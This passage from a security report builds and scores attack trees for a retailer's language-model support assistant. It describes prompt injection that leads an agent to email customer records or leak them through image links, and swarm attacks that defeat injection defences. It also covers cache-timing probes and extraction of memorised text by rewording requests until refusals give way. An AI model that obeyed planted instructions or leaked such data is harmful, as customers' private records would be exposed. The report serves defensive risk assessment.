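| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The first column covers one attempt and the others cover up to 64, so some of the increase may come from more attempts rather than better wording. Even so, a test with old attack texts would make all seven models look much safer than they are against a persistent attacker.

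The difference between the last two columns matters for d1 and d2. The assistant has to use a tool to send an email (d1), but it only has to write an address in its answer to leak data through an image (d2). If the retailer's model behaves similarly, d2 may be the easier way to leak data. The experiment didn't test image addresses, so the team should try both.

### Would better filters or training remove leaf B?

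B could plausibly become less important. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attack texts had largely stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Fewer than 1% of the attacks collected from Gray Swan's competition now work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Training against injection rewards a model for following the system prompt and the user while ignoring instructions in other text. Filters are meant to detect an injection before the model reads it.

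Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested newer attacks. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the model to take an irrelevant but harmless action, and let a group of cooperating AI agents make up to 320 attempts at each. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted in 66 scenarios, and the six others resisted in only 1 to 10. Within the first 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by agents using the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 87% of attacks by agents using Gemini 4 Argon itself. A model that passes a test today may therefore fail once attackers have stronger models.

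The researchers had switched off the defences around the Gemini models, and the models might have resisted a harmful request more. But harmless-looking actions are a fair test for the retailer, because its attacker wants an ordinary lookup or email. The three openly available models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one scenario. They may be a better guide than Gemini 4 Argon, because the retailer has its own copy of a supplier's model. The retailer's fine-tuning on old tickets could also weaken the supplier's training against injection, and the team should test for that.

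Filters struggle on a support forum because genuine posts are full of instructions to open a menu or reset a device. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Their own small detector wrongly flagged only 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on the page's format, and judging by its accuracy figures, it missed about 2% to 8% of attacks. It may do worse elsewhere, because the researchers trained it on examples from the same collection as the test pages. Some of them also work for Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. If the retailer's forum had 10,000 posts, 10 of them malicious, staff would have to review about 135 harmless posts to find nearly all of the 10, even at the detector's best rates.

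Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. Chen and colleagues found that in about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. A separate check that blocks the page may help, but asking the assistant to watch for suspicious text is a much weaker defence.

Simple changes to the prompt may do very little to stop injection. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters and prompt-based defences on small, openly available models in a simulated bank. Most had little effect. With one model, attacks succeeded 82% of the time without a defence, and placing trusted instructions around the outside text slightly raised that rate. The exact figures don't carry over to today's best models, which are much stronger than those tested.

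Stronger restrictions can make an assistant less useful. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast. Many appeared effective because they suppressed outside text in tests where the agent didn't need it. The retailer's assistant does need outside text, because when a customer asks how to reset a router, the answer consists of instructions from a help page.

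A team also can't test every wording to prove that B is impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible texts of 50 tokens. Damianakis and Psounis group attacks by what they manipulate: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its readability, the reason to comply, the imagined situation or the form of the answer. The team can write harmless tests for each group and try them through both the chat and the forum. The results show which kinds of text often work, but they don't prove that other texts will fail.

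B should therefore stay in the tree, and filters and training should appear beside it as defences that reduce the attacker's chances. If the team deleted B because a new model had passed its tests, the tree would lose the attacks {a1, B, C}, {a2, B, d1} and {a2, B, d2}. The remaining attacks that need C, d1 or d2 all depend on a poisoned or replaced model, so restricting the lookup tool, the email addresses and the images would seem far less urgent than it is.

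## Data extraction branches

People use the word "leakage" for at least five things an attacker might get out of a system with a language model. Leaves E and F of the retailer's attack tree cover only one, personal details that the model memorised from old tickets. The other four are records that a tool can read, text in the current context, data from other people's sessions, and the model itself. Natanzi and Tang argue that a privacy evaluation has to specify where the data is, because each place needs its own controls. For example, training a model to memorise less doesn't stop a lookup tool from reading anybody's record.

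| What the attacker wants | What has to be true | How the attacker gets it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records a tool can read | The session's permissions cover other people's records (C) | Makes the model use the tool | The server limits the tool to the logged-in customer |
| Text in the context | The context contains something private, and the attacker can receive the output | Makes the model repeat it | Keep secrets out of the context and limit where output can go |
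| Data from other sessions | Customers share a cache, or the software mixes up sessions | Times the answers, or simply receives the wrong data | Separate caches and sessions |
| Memorised data (E and F) | The training text contained personal details | Prompts the model until it writes them | Keep personal data out of fine-tuning |
| The model itself | The attacker can reach its files or send it many queries | Copies the files or trains an imitation | Restrict access to the files and watch for bulk querying |

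### Tools and the current context

The lookup tool is the retailer's most serious problem of the five, because it returns accurate, up-to-date records on request. Even if the model had memorised nothing, adding old tickets to the retrieval store would create a similar problem unless the server checked permissions before adding a passage to the context.

Attackers learn little from the context of their own session beyond the system prompt and tool descriptions, which should contain no secrets anyway. A victim's session holds more, but to extract it the attacker needs a prompt injection and a way to send the data out, such as an email or an image link.

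### What a shared cache can reveal

Before a model writes anything, it computes intermediate values for every token in its context. This is slow for a long prompt, so many services save the values and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains that this reuse shortens the time before the first token of the answer arrives. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at the beginning of someone else's prompt and measure the delay. An unusually short delay suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

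The attacker can guess a cached prompt one token at a time. Suppose the prompt contains a six-digit order number, which the model reads as two three-digit tokens. Guessing the whole number could take 1,000,000 attempts, but guessing one token and then the other takes at most 2,000. This works only if the attacker knows all the text before the number and the cache matches single tokens rather than longer blocks. Each guess may enter the cache, so measuring the same guess twice can give a false match.

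*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial services and found seven, including OpenAI's, that shared a cache among all their users. Providers may have changed this since. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) considers a customer-support application whose users share one model, and finds that the danger depends on the length of the matching text, model size, load and hardware. A measurement on one server is therefore weak evidence about another.

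Data can also cross between sessions through an ordinary software bug. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in open-source software used by ChatGPT that exposed active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

The fictional retailer runs the model on its own server. It shares cached values only for the system prompt and tool descriptions, which are the same for everyone, and keeps the rest separate for each session. The tree therefore has no leaf for a shared cache. The team should record this assumption, because it may no longer hold if the retailer moves the model to an outside service.

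### Memorised text in production models

Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce some of its training text word for word. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted the open model GPT-J-6B with a blank email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data. The researchers had to check each address against that data, because a model prompted for an address will nearly always write something that looks like one. An attacker would also need to check the addresses, but usually doesn't have the training data.

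Commercial chatbots have training and filters meant to stop them from reproducing their training data. An early attack got around these by making ChatGPT repeat the word "poem" until it began to write other text. The longest passage of training data the attackers recovered was slightly over 4,000 characters.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered far more in August and September 2025. They tried thirteen books on four models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked for an exact continuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book, and counted only closely matching passages of at least 100 words. These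 are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The method failed when tested on a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. This suggests that it detects memorised text rather than good guesses.

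The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and even so, most attempts on the books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. Newer models have replaced all four. The study is good evidence that a commercial model's safeguards can fail to contain what it memorised. It is weak evidence about how much a support assistant memorises, partly because a customer's address may appear in a single ticket, while a famous novel exists in many copies online.

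### Memorised text in a fine-tuned assistant

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, studied a system closer to the retailer's assistant. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 8,438 customer dialogues about tasks such as restaurant and hotel bookings. Before each reply, the model wrote a short structured summary of what the customer wanted, which could include a name, a time or a phone number.

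The researchers generated 10,000 outputs from a nearly empty prompt and kept the 100 summaries that were most predictable to the model. At best, 67% of the individual values and 26% of the complete summaries matched the training data. Without the ranking, the method that reached 67% got only about 11% of values right. When the researchers supplied part of a real summary, the best results rose to 100% for values and over 70% for complete summaries.

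These figures probably overstate the danger to the retailer. They count a restaurant's name as a correct value, although it identifies no customer. The ranking needs the probability of each token, which the retailer's chat page doesn't show. An attacker could partly make up for this by asking the same question many times and seeing which answer recurs. The partial summaries came from the training data, whereas a real attacker would already have to know part of a customer's record, as a scammer with a stolen address list might.

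Zhang and colleagues argue that such an assistant does not memorise customers' own messages, because it learns to write only the summaries, actions and replies. This protects the retailer less than it seems to, because the replies it learns from often repeat customers' details, for example when staff confirm the address for a new router.

### Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference estimates whether a particular record was in the training data. It relies on models being more confident about text they have seen before. Zhang and colleagues ranked their results the same way. Membership inference is often unreliable on its own. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested a strong attack that compares the target with many reference models, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical pretraining conditions. AUC is the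 probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training example higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attacks can do better on models trained on the same data several times, as often happens in fine-tuning.

Precision is worse when few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 names, of which 100 appear in the tickets, and the attack flags half of the members but only 5% of the non-members. It flags 50 members and 495 non-members, so about nine in ten of its hits are wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a substantial drop of this kind in the precision of a leading attack, and recommends using the attack to rank records in an audit.

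The harm depends on the data. Few people mind if a stranger learns that they once had trouble with a router, but if a clinic trained a model on the records of its HIV patients, learning that a person's records were in the training data would be enough to reveal their diagnosis.

Model inversion tries to reconstruct a typical input or a sensitive attribute from the model's outputs. With a face-recognition model, an attacker can keep adjusting an image until the model classifies it as a certain person with high confidence. The result may resemble that person without matching any photograph in the training data. With the retailer's model, an attacker who knew a customer's name and town could prompt it with those details and compare the probabilities it assigns to different products as the next word. Those probabilities might reflect that customer's ticket or only what people in the town tend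 to buy, so inversion is weaker evidence about an individual than extraction.

### Copying a model or imitating it

To copy a model, an attacker needs access to its files in the registry, on the live server or in a backup. The copy includes everything the model memorised, and the thief can question it without filters or limits and see the probability of every token. Ordinary controls apply here, such as few accounts that can read the files, encrypted backups and an alert when a large file leaves the network. (A malicious model file could also carry out the theft, by the route in leaf X.)

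An imitator sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains their own model on them, without ever touching the files. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The imitation behaves similarly on the tasks the questions covered, but it has different parameters and doesn't acquire a ticket the original memorised unless that ticket appeared in an answer.

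In the largest case Anthropic has reported, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Anthropic said the exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and alleged that the aim was to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The figures and attribution are Anthropic's own. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a joint report by the NSA, the FBI and CISA that makes similar allegations against Alibaba and five other companies. The report puts the total at "millions" of exchanges, which supports the general allegation but not Anthropic's exact count.

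A rival that imitated the retailer's assistant would gain a source of decent advice about routers. This is not one of the harms the retailer rated, and it doesn't lead to the root of the tree. A copied file matters to the root because it is another way to satisfy F.

### Expanding leaves E and F

For the retailer, the two leaves might look like this:

- E: the model memorised records during fine-tuning (sequential AND)
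  - Replies with personal details enter the training data
  - The fine-tuning job fixes some of them in the parameters
  - A version trained on them is still live or in the registry
- F: the attacker can query the model (sequential AND)
  - The attacker gets access (OR)
    - Through a customer account on the chat page
    - Through a stolen copy of the model
  - The attacker's prompts make the model write the details
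  - The attacker can tell real details from invented ones

Nagaraja and Bahsi use the same AND link in their healthcare trees, where one attack needs both a model trained on sensitive records and exposed access to that model. The retailer can therefore stop {E, F} by removing either leaf. It can't remove F without closing the chat, but it can make F harder to carry out.

An output filter can compare each answer with the customer database and block any match, but it will miss an address the attacker has asked the model to spell backwards. Ahmed and colleagues got around real safeguards with little effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro's protection against reciting copyrighted text stopped some answers until they changed a setting and the wording of the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to write long continuations but did not refuse shorter ones. GPT-4.1 sometimes complied with a request it had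 refused earlier.

A rate limit only lengthens the attack. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes measuring risk by the expected number of queries needed to recover a text. If one answer in 20,000 contains a memorised address, an attacker needs 20,000 questions on average. With a limit of 200 questions a day, this takes one account 100 days, but 100 accounts can do it in a day. A determined attacker can get more accounts without much difficulty. In an earlier distillation case, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes Anthropic as finding a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones. The retailer should still set a limit because it makes bulk questioning slower and easier to notice. Neither a limit nor a filter affects somebody with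 a stolen copy.

### Keeping personal data out of fine-tuning

If the model never trains on a customer's details, it can't memorise them, so an attacker can't extract them by questioning it. This removes E and leaves ten attack sets. The retailer loses very little, because the model needs to learn how staff diagnose a faulty router, not who owned it. When the assistant needs an address, the lookup tool can supply the current one.

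The safest way is to stop using real tickets. Staff could write example conversations with made-up customers, based on the problems that come up most often. This would also make poisoning harder, because a dishonest customer could no longer get a ticket into the training data, although an insider still could.

If the retailer fine-tuned its current model again on the new examples, the model might still retain details from earlier rounds. The retailer should instead fine-tune the supplier's original model and delete the old versions from the registry and the backups. The ticket archive still needs protection from ordinary theft.

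De-identification, which means removing or replacing personal details in real tickets, is a weaker alternative. Suppose the retailer has 50,000 tickets with three personal details in each, and a program finds 98% of them. The other 3,000 stay in the training data. Even a perfectly redacted ticket may identify somebody, for example if the complaint comes from the only pharmacy in a named village. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites research in which attackers used the context to reconstruct redacted names and other details with high accuracy. It also mentions removing duplicates, and a method that randomly leaves tokens out of the training calculation, which reduces word-for-word memorisation but has no formal guarantee. With any of these measures, E should stay in the tree as a less likely leaf.

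### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does provide a formal guarantee. It limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models:

`P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ`

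The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, if ε is 1, including a customer's ticket can make any outcome, such as an attacker extracting that ticket, at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 8, the factor is almost 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

The usual method, DP-SGD, computes how each training example would change the parameters, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the sum of the capped changes. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model.

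The guarantee covers whatever the team counts as one record. If each ticket is a record and a customer has written ten, the ε for that customer is up to ten times as large, so the retailer should count all of a customer's tickets as one record. Repeated training also weakens the guarantee. Four quarterly models trained on the same tickets, each with an ε of 2, have a combined ε of up to 8 for an attacker who can query all four. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites evidence that access to several versions of a model increases the risk of extraction.

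Differential privacy makes extraction less likely but not impossible. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), attackers planted training data that made GPT-2 Small memorise a secret they had never seen, and they recovered a social security number even after training with DP-SGD. This doesn't refute the mathematics, which only limits a probability, but it shows that knowing a model was trained with DP-SGD is not enough to rule out extraction. A team that relies on differential privacy should document ε, δ and what counts as one record, then plant invented records in the training data and try to extract them.

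For the retailer, leaving out the personal details is simpler and more effective. Differential privacy is more useful to an organisation such as a hospital, whose model may have to learn general patterns from real patients' records.

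## Scoring the tree

The retailer's attack tree lists eleven ways for customer records to reach an attacker but doesn't rank them. To rank them, the team gives each leaf a value and combines the values up the tree, as Schneier did with the costs of opening a safe. The team first has to choose what kind of value to use, based on the decision it wants to make.

| Kind of score | What the team has to know | Decision it can support |
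|---|---|---|
| Ordered rating, such as Low, Moderate or High | The design, the existing controls and roughly how skilled the attackers are | Which harm to work on first, and whether a control closes the easiest route |
| CVSS exploitability, from a standard formula for rating software flaws | The access, conditions and privileges that each step requires | Which of several controls makes the same path harder to attack |
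| Probability | How often each step succeeds and how the steps depend on one another | Whether a control is worth its cost |

### How MATRA rates a route

In the fourth and last stage of MATRA, the method by Van hamme and colleagues, the analyst rates the likelihood of each route at the bottom of a tree, such as a hidden instruction in a support email. The first three stages are analysing the system, rating the harm and building the trees.

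The analyst starts with the capability fit, which compares the attacker's capability with the skill the route requires. An attacker with low capability has a High fit for a route that needs little skill, a Moderate fit for one that needs moderate skill and a Low fit for one that needs a lot. Next comes the residual success likelihood, the chance that the route works despite the existing controls. It is High if there are none. The analyst then looks up the combination:

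| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An attacker with several routes to the same objective will take the easiest, so the objective (an OR node) gets the highest rating among its routes. The harm occurs only if all the objectives succeed, so the whole scenario (an AND node) gets the lowest rating among its objectives. The analyst then counts Low, Moderate and High as 1, 2 and 3 and multiplies the likelihood by the impact to get a risk between 1 and 9.

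For accidents, the analyst estimates how likely the error is to happen on its own, because there is no attacker whose capability could be rated. The route's rating can't be higher than that estimate.

### The OpenClaw results

Van hamme and colleagues applied these rules to the small booking company and its OpenClaw agent. They worked through three harms in detail, all with an impact of High:

| Harm | Source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
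|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | None | High | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | Container without network access | High | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | Malicious customer | Container, email allow-list and output sanitisation | Low | 3 |
| Booking platform overloaded | Competitor | None | High | 9 |
| Booking platform overloaded | Competitor | Limits on database queries | Low | 3 |
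| Booking records corrupted | Accident | None | Moderate | 6 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Read-only database role | Low | 3 |

In the customer data theft objective, manipulating the agent stays High throughout because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job. Getting the data out also stays High when the container is the only control, because data can still leave through email and image addresses. An objective takes the rating of its easiest route, so closing one of several equally easy routes doesn't lower the score.

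The risk falls only when the company also limits who can receive the agent's emails and removes or rewrites any web address that carries encoded data before an answer reaches the messaging app. The maximum rule hides some progress, because the container has removed a route. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all the feasible routes as well as the easiest one. Closing d1 (email to any address) might be a sensible first step for the retailer, even if the score doesn't change while d2 (images from any address) stays open.

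In the overload scenario, a web page contains an instruction for the agent to run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. A time limit, a check on the query's estimated cost and a cap on connections reduce the risk to 3. The container doesn't help either, since the agent needs access to the database to do its work.

The accident is the faulty command that cancels every old booking instead of only the unpaid ones. Its likelihood is Moderate because the model first has to make the mistake, after which the agent's permission to change records lets the command take effect. A read-only role removes that permission, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the bookings the developer wanted cancelled. Van hamme and colleagues mention an alternative that would keep this function, in which a person confirms each change before it becomes final, but they don't score it.

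### Checking the ratings

The impact of the accident is High because each scenario takes its highest rating across all attackers and causes. The business had rated accidental corruption of the database only Moderate. With that rating, the read-only role would reduce the risk from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3, and the accident would rank lower among the company's problems.

The drop in risk to 3 for stolen data depends on the capability fit. In the combination table, a route with a High fit stays Moderate even if controls leave it a Low chance of success, which would make the risk 6. The route becomes Low only if getting the data out takes at least moderate skill, because a customer with low capability then no longer has a High fit. In the overload scenario, the competitor has moderate capability, so the route becomes Low only if it takes high skill, which a query that joins a table to itself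 does not seem to need.

A risk of 3 is also the lowest score the method can give any harm with a High impact, because the likelihood can't go below Low. Leaf C would probably be Low if the retailer's server rejects lookups of other customers, but it might also be Low if a filter merely blocks most attempts. The team should record which leaves have an enforced control, like the server's, because the grade doesn't distinguish one from a fairly good filter.

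The numbers look more precise than they are. A frequent nuisance (High likelihood, Low impact) and a rare disaster (Low likelihood, High impact) both score 3, but few businesses would treat them alike. A risk of 6 also isn't measurably twice a risk of 3.

An attack's grade can depend heavily on where the boundaries between grades fall. Moia and colleagues scored several attacks with OWASP's Risk Rating, which rates likelihood and impact from 0 to 9 and counts 6 or more as High. One attack scores 5.8 for both and is graded Medium. Another scores 4.8 for likelihood and 6.8 for impact and is graded High, although the product of its two scores is slightly smaller. A third attack is Low under OWASP's method but Medium under CVSS. Teams should therefore compare grades only within one method and recheck any score close to a boundary.

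### Rating part of the retailer's tree

Suppose the retailer's team applies these rules to four of its attack sets, with invented ratings. Typing a message as a customer (a1) or planting a post as a scammer (a2) takes little skill. Making the model obey (B) takes moderate skill, and the supplier's training stops some attempts, so B is Moderate. Poisoning the tickets (P) takes a lot of skill, and some of the poisoned tickets might not be selected, so P is Low. An engineer with access to the registry can easily replace the model (R) without needing approval.

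| Attack set | Attacker | Leaf ratings | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, B, C} | Dishonest customer | High, Moderate, High | Moderate | 6 |
| {a2, B, d1} | Scammer | High, Moderate, High | Moderate | 6 |
| {P, C} | Dishonest customer | Low, High | Low | 3 |
| {R, C} | Insider | High, High | High | 9 |

The insider ranks first, although the retailer has thousands of customers and only a few engineers with access to the registry, because the method rates how easily an attacker could succeed, not how often anybody tries. Van hamme and colleagues leave motive out here because they have already dropped attackers without a credible one. Leaving it out is reasonable when deciding whether a weakness exists, and requiring a second person's approval is an easy way to fix this one. But the ranking gives the team no basis for telling its managers that insiders attack more often than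 customers.

If the server limits lookups to the logged-in customer, C becomes Low and every set containing it falls to 3. The root stays at 9 because a replaced model could still email a victim's records to the insider. As in the OpenClaw case, the highest score falls only when the team deals with every equally easy route.

### Calculating a CVSS exploitability score

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit whose members respond to security incidents. Its main score runs from 0 to 10 and combines the harm a flaw can do with its exploitability, meaning how easy it is to attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi use the exploitability part of version 3.1 to score the leaves of their healthcare trees:

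`E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI`

Each letter pair stands for a property of the attack, and FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* assigns a fixed weight to each possible answer. These are the weights that matter for the healthcare trees:

| Property | Question | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | From where can the attacker reach the flaw? | Any network 0.85, a neighbouring network 0.62 |
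| AC, attack complexity | Does the attack need special conditions? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, an ordinary account 0.62, an administrator's account 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Does somebody else have to do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

One leaf is the hijacking of a clinician's account. The attack works over any network, has low complexity, requires an ordinary account and needs no action by anyone else, so it scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that strong multi-factor authentication raises the required privileges to an administrator's, which replaces 0.62 with 0.27 and lowers the score to 1.23. If login sessions also expire quickly, the complexity rises to high and the score drops to 0.71. The most a leaf can score is 3.89, when every factor is at its easiest for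 the attacker.

The rules for combining leaves are like MATRA's. An OR takes the maximum, and an AND or sequential AND takes the minimum. Nagaraja and Bahsi score harm only at the root. They draw one tree for interference with medical procedures, one for leaked health records and one for loss of access. For each tree they count one kind of harm as High, which contributes 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 points. They then add the path's exploitability and round up to get the final score.

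### The prompt-injection path and its controls

In the tree for interference with medical procedures, prompt injection requires one of five preconditions: a hijacked account, a hijacked user's machine, a malicious authorised user, a stolen access key or an intercepted connection. The easiest precondition and the injection itself both score 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculate the path's score with different controls, and rate each control's cost from 1 to 4 based on the engineering, infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience it involves.

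| Controls | Preconditions | Injection | Path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| One precondition hardened | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| All preconditions hardened | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Injection hardened only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All preconditions hardened, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

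Binding a session to one device makes it harder to exploit a hijacked machine, but an attacker can still hijack the account, so hardening one precondition achieves little. Hardening all five lowers the path's score to 1.62. If the hospital can't change its infrastructure that much, controls on the injection itself, such as normalising unusual characters and marking outside text as data, lower the score to 2.22.

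The 2.22 comes from assuming that such controls raise the attack complexity from low to high. Tests by Zhu and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since most filters and prompt-based defences had little effect. A team that copies this calculation should first test whether the control makes its own model harder to manipulate.

Adding a person who approves risky actions doesn't lower the path's score, because the preconditions already set the minimum. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage, since it saves a team from paying twice for the same reduction. That goes too far. If an attacker has to get through two steps, making either of them less likely to succeed also makes the whole attack less likely. The minimum rule gives no credit for a second layer of defence, so a team that relies on it could drop a useful one. (Nagaraja and Bahsi do still recommend human approval for governance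 and as a last resort.)

Logging and alerts don't change these scores, because they don't make an individual attempt harder. They can still shorten an attack or limit the loss, so the team needs another way to assess them.

### Why so many paths score 7.5

Before any controls, 13 of the 15 attack branches in the three healthcare trees have a final score of 7.5. The other two are intercepted web traffic, at 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, at 6.5. The scores therefore barely help a hospital decide whether to begin with prompt injection, model tampering or stolen sessions.

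Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering to their choice of attacks that are easy to reach over a network, together with one High impact per goal. The highest score their settings allow is 7.5, because an exploitability of 3.89 and an impact of 3.60 add up to 7.49, which rounds to 7.5. The OR rule adds to the clustering, because a branch needs only one easy alternative at each stage to reach that maximum, however hard the others are.

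One defence of scoring is that the change in score after adding a control matters more than the starting score, and that the tree shows where the weakness lies. This is fair when comparing controls on one path, but it doesn't make the scores useful for choosing among paths, which is what most teams want from a ranking.

CVSS also lacks a way to describe a model's behaviour. A model that obeys half of all planted instructions is very different from one that obeys one in a thousand, but the only obvious place to record this is attack complexity, which is either low or high. None of the four properties covers what a model remembers, so Nagaraja and Bahsi have to assume that the model memorised health records before they score the extraction of training data. At the retailer, this would mean assuming that leaf E holds, even though leaving personal details out of the training data would remove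 it.

Nagaraja and Bahsi expect CVSS 4.0 to suit these systems better because it describes an attack's requirements in more detail. However, *SkillVetBench* (2026), which assesses add-ons for agents, finds that version 4.0 has no metric for how easily a prompt can hijack a model, or for harm that grows as one add-on affects another. Its data-exposure and supply-chain examples score only 1.84 and 2.30 under CVSS, although both are suspicious under the benchmark's own risk rating. Because that rating was invented for the benchmark, the difference doesn't prove that CVSS is wrong, but it is easy to confirm that CVSS lacks those metrics.

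### When an average hides the easy route

Unusually, the healthcare method sets the attack complexity of the injection to the value that most of its preconditions have, or to high if there is a tie. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that the way an attacker gets into position affects how difficult the next step is.

Their own example shows what can go wrong. An attacker has two alternative preconditions, both with low complexity, and the injection that follows scores 2.84. The defender hardens one precondition, raising its complexity to high while the other stays low. The tie rule then makes the injection's complexity high, and its score falls to 1.62. The path's score is the minimum along it, so it can't exceed 1.62 either. But the attack is no harder than before, because the attacker can use the other precondition, which is unchanged and leads to the same injection.

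Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative. In risk assessment, a conservative assumption normally overstates the danger, but this one lowers the score and favours the defender.

The same thing could happen at the retailer. If the team made it harder to plant a forum post, a majority rule could lower B's rating in every session, even though customers could still type instructions into the chat. A safer calculation treats each precondition and the injection that follows it as a separate route, takes the minimum along each route, and takes the maximum across routes. In the example with two preconditions, hardening one would leave the score unchanged as long as the other is at least as easy as the injection.

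The main results for prompt injection don't depend on this flaw. With all five preconditions hardened, the easiest of them scores 1.62, which is the minimum regardless of what happens to the injection. The 2.22 comes from controls that act directly on the injection. Teams should be more suspicious of a reduction from hardening only some of the alternatives.

### Scores borrowed from other flaws

A system that hasn't been built yet has no known flaws to score, so Nagaraja and Bahsi find a similar flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and copy its rating. This makes their work easy to check, and checking it shows how much the scores depend on which record they chose.

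The healthcare tree bases its score for direct prompt injection on a flaw in EmailGPT, a service that helps people write emails. MITRE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), the official record, rates the flaw as open to attackers on a neighbouring network, which gives an exploitability score of 2.84. CERT.hr's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) rates it as open to attackers on any network and gives 3.9, the value the tree uses. The official record is also inconsistent, since an attacker needs no privileges under its version 3.1 rating but needs an ordinary account under its version 4.0 rating.

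The choice makes no difference to the path here, because indirect injection also scores 3.89. That score comes from a flaw in a Gmail component of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025) marks the flaw as disputed, because the supplier blames code that a user wrote against its security advice. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46059* shows two overall scores, 8.3 from Red Hat and 9.8 from the CVE programme. Both scores use the same values for all four exploitability properties and differ only on the harm and how far it spreads. This supports using only the exploitability part of such scores and rating the harm at the root.

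The match is looser for the hijacked user's machine. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-22457*, one of the three flaws behind that leaf is in Ivanti gateways, which connect remote staff to an office network. These are company equipment, not a clinician's computer. The record includes one rating with low attack complexity and another with high, which give scores of 3.89 and 2.22.

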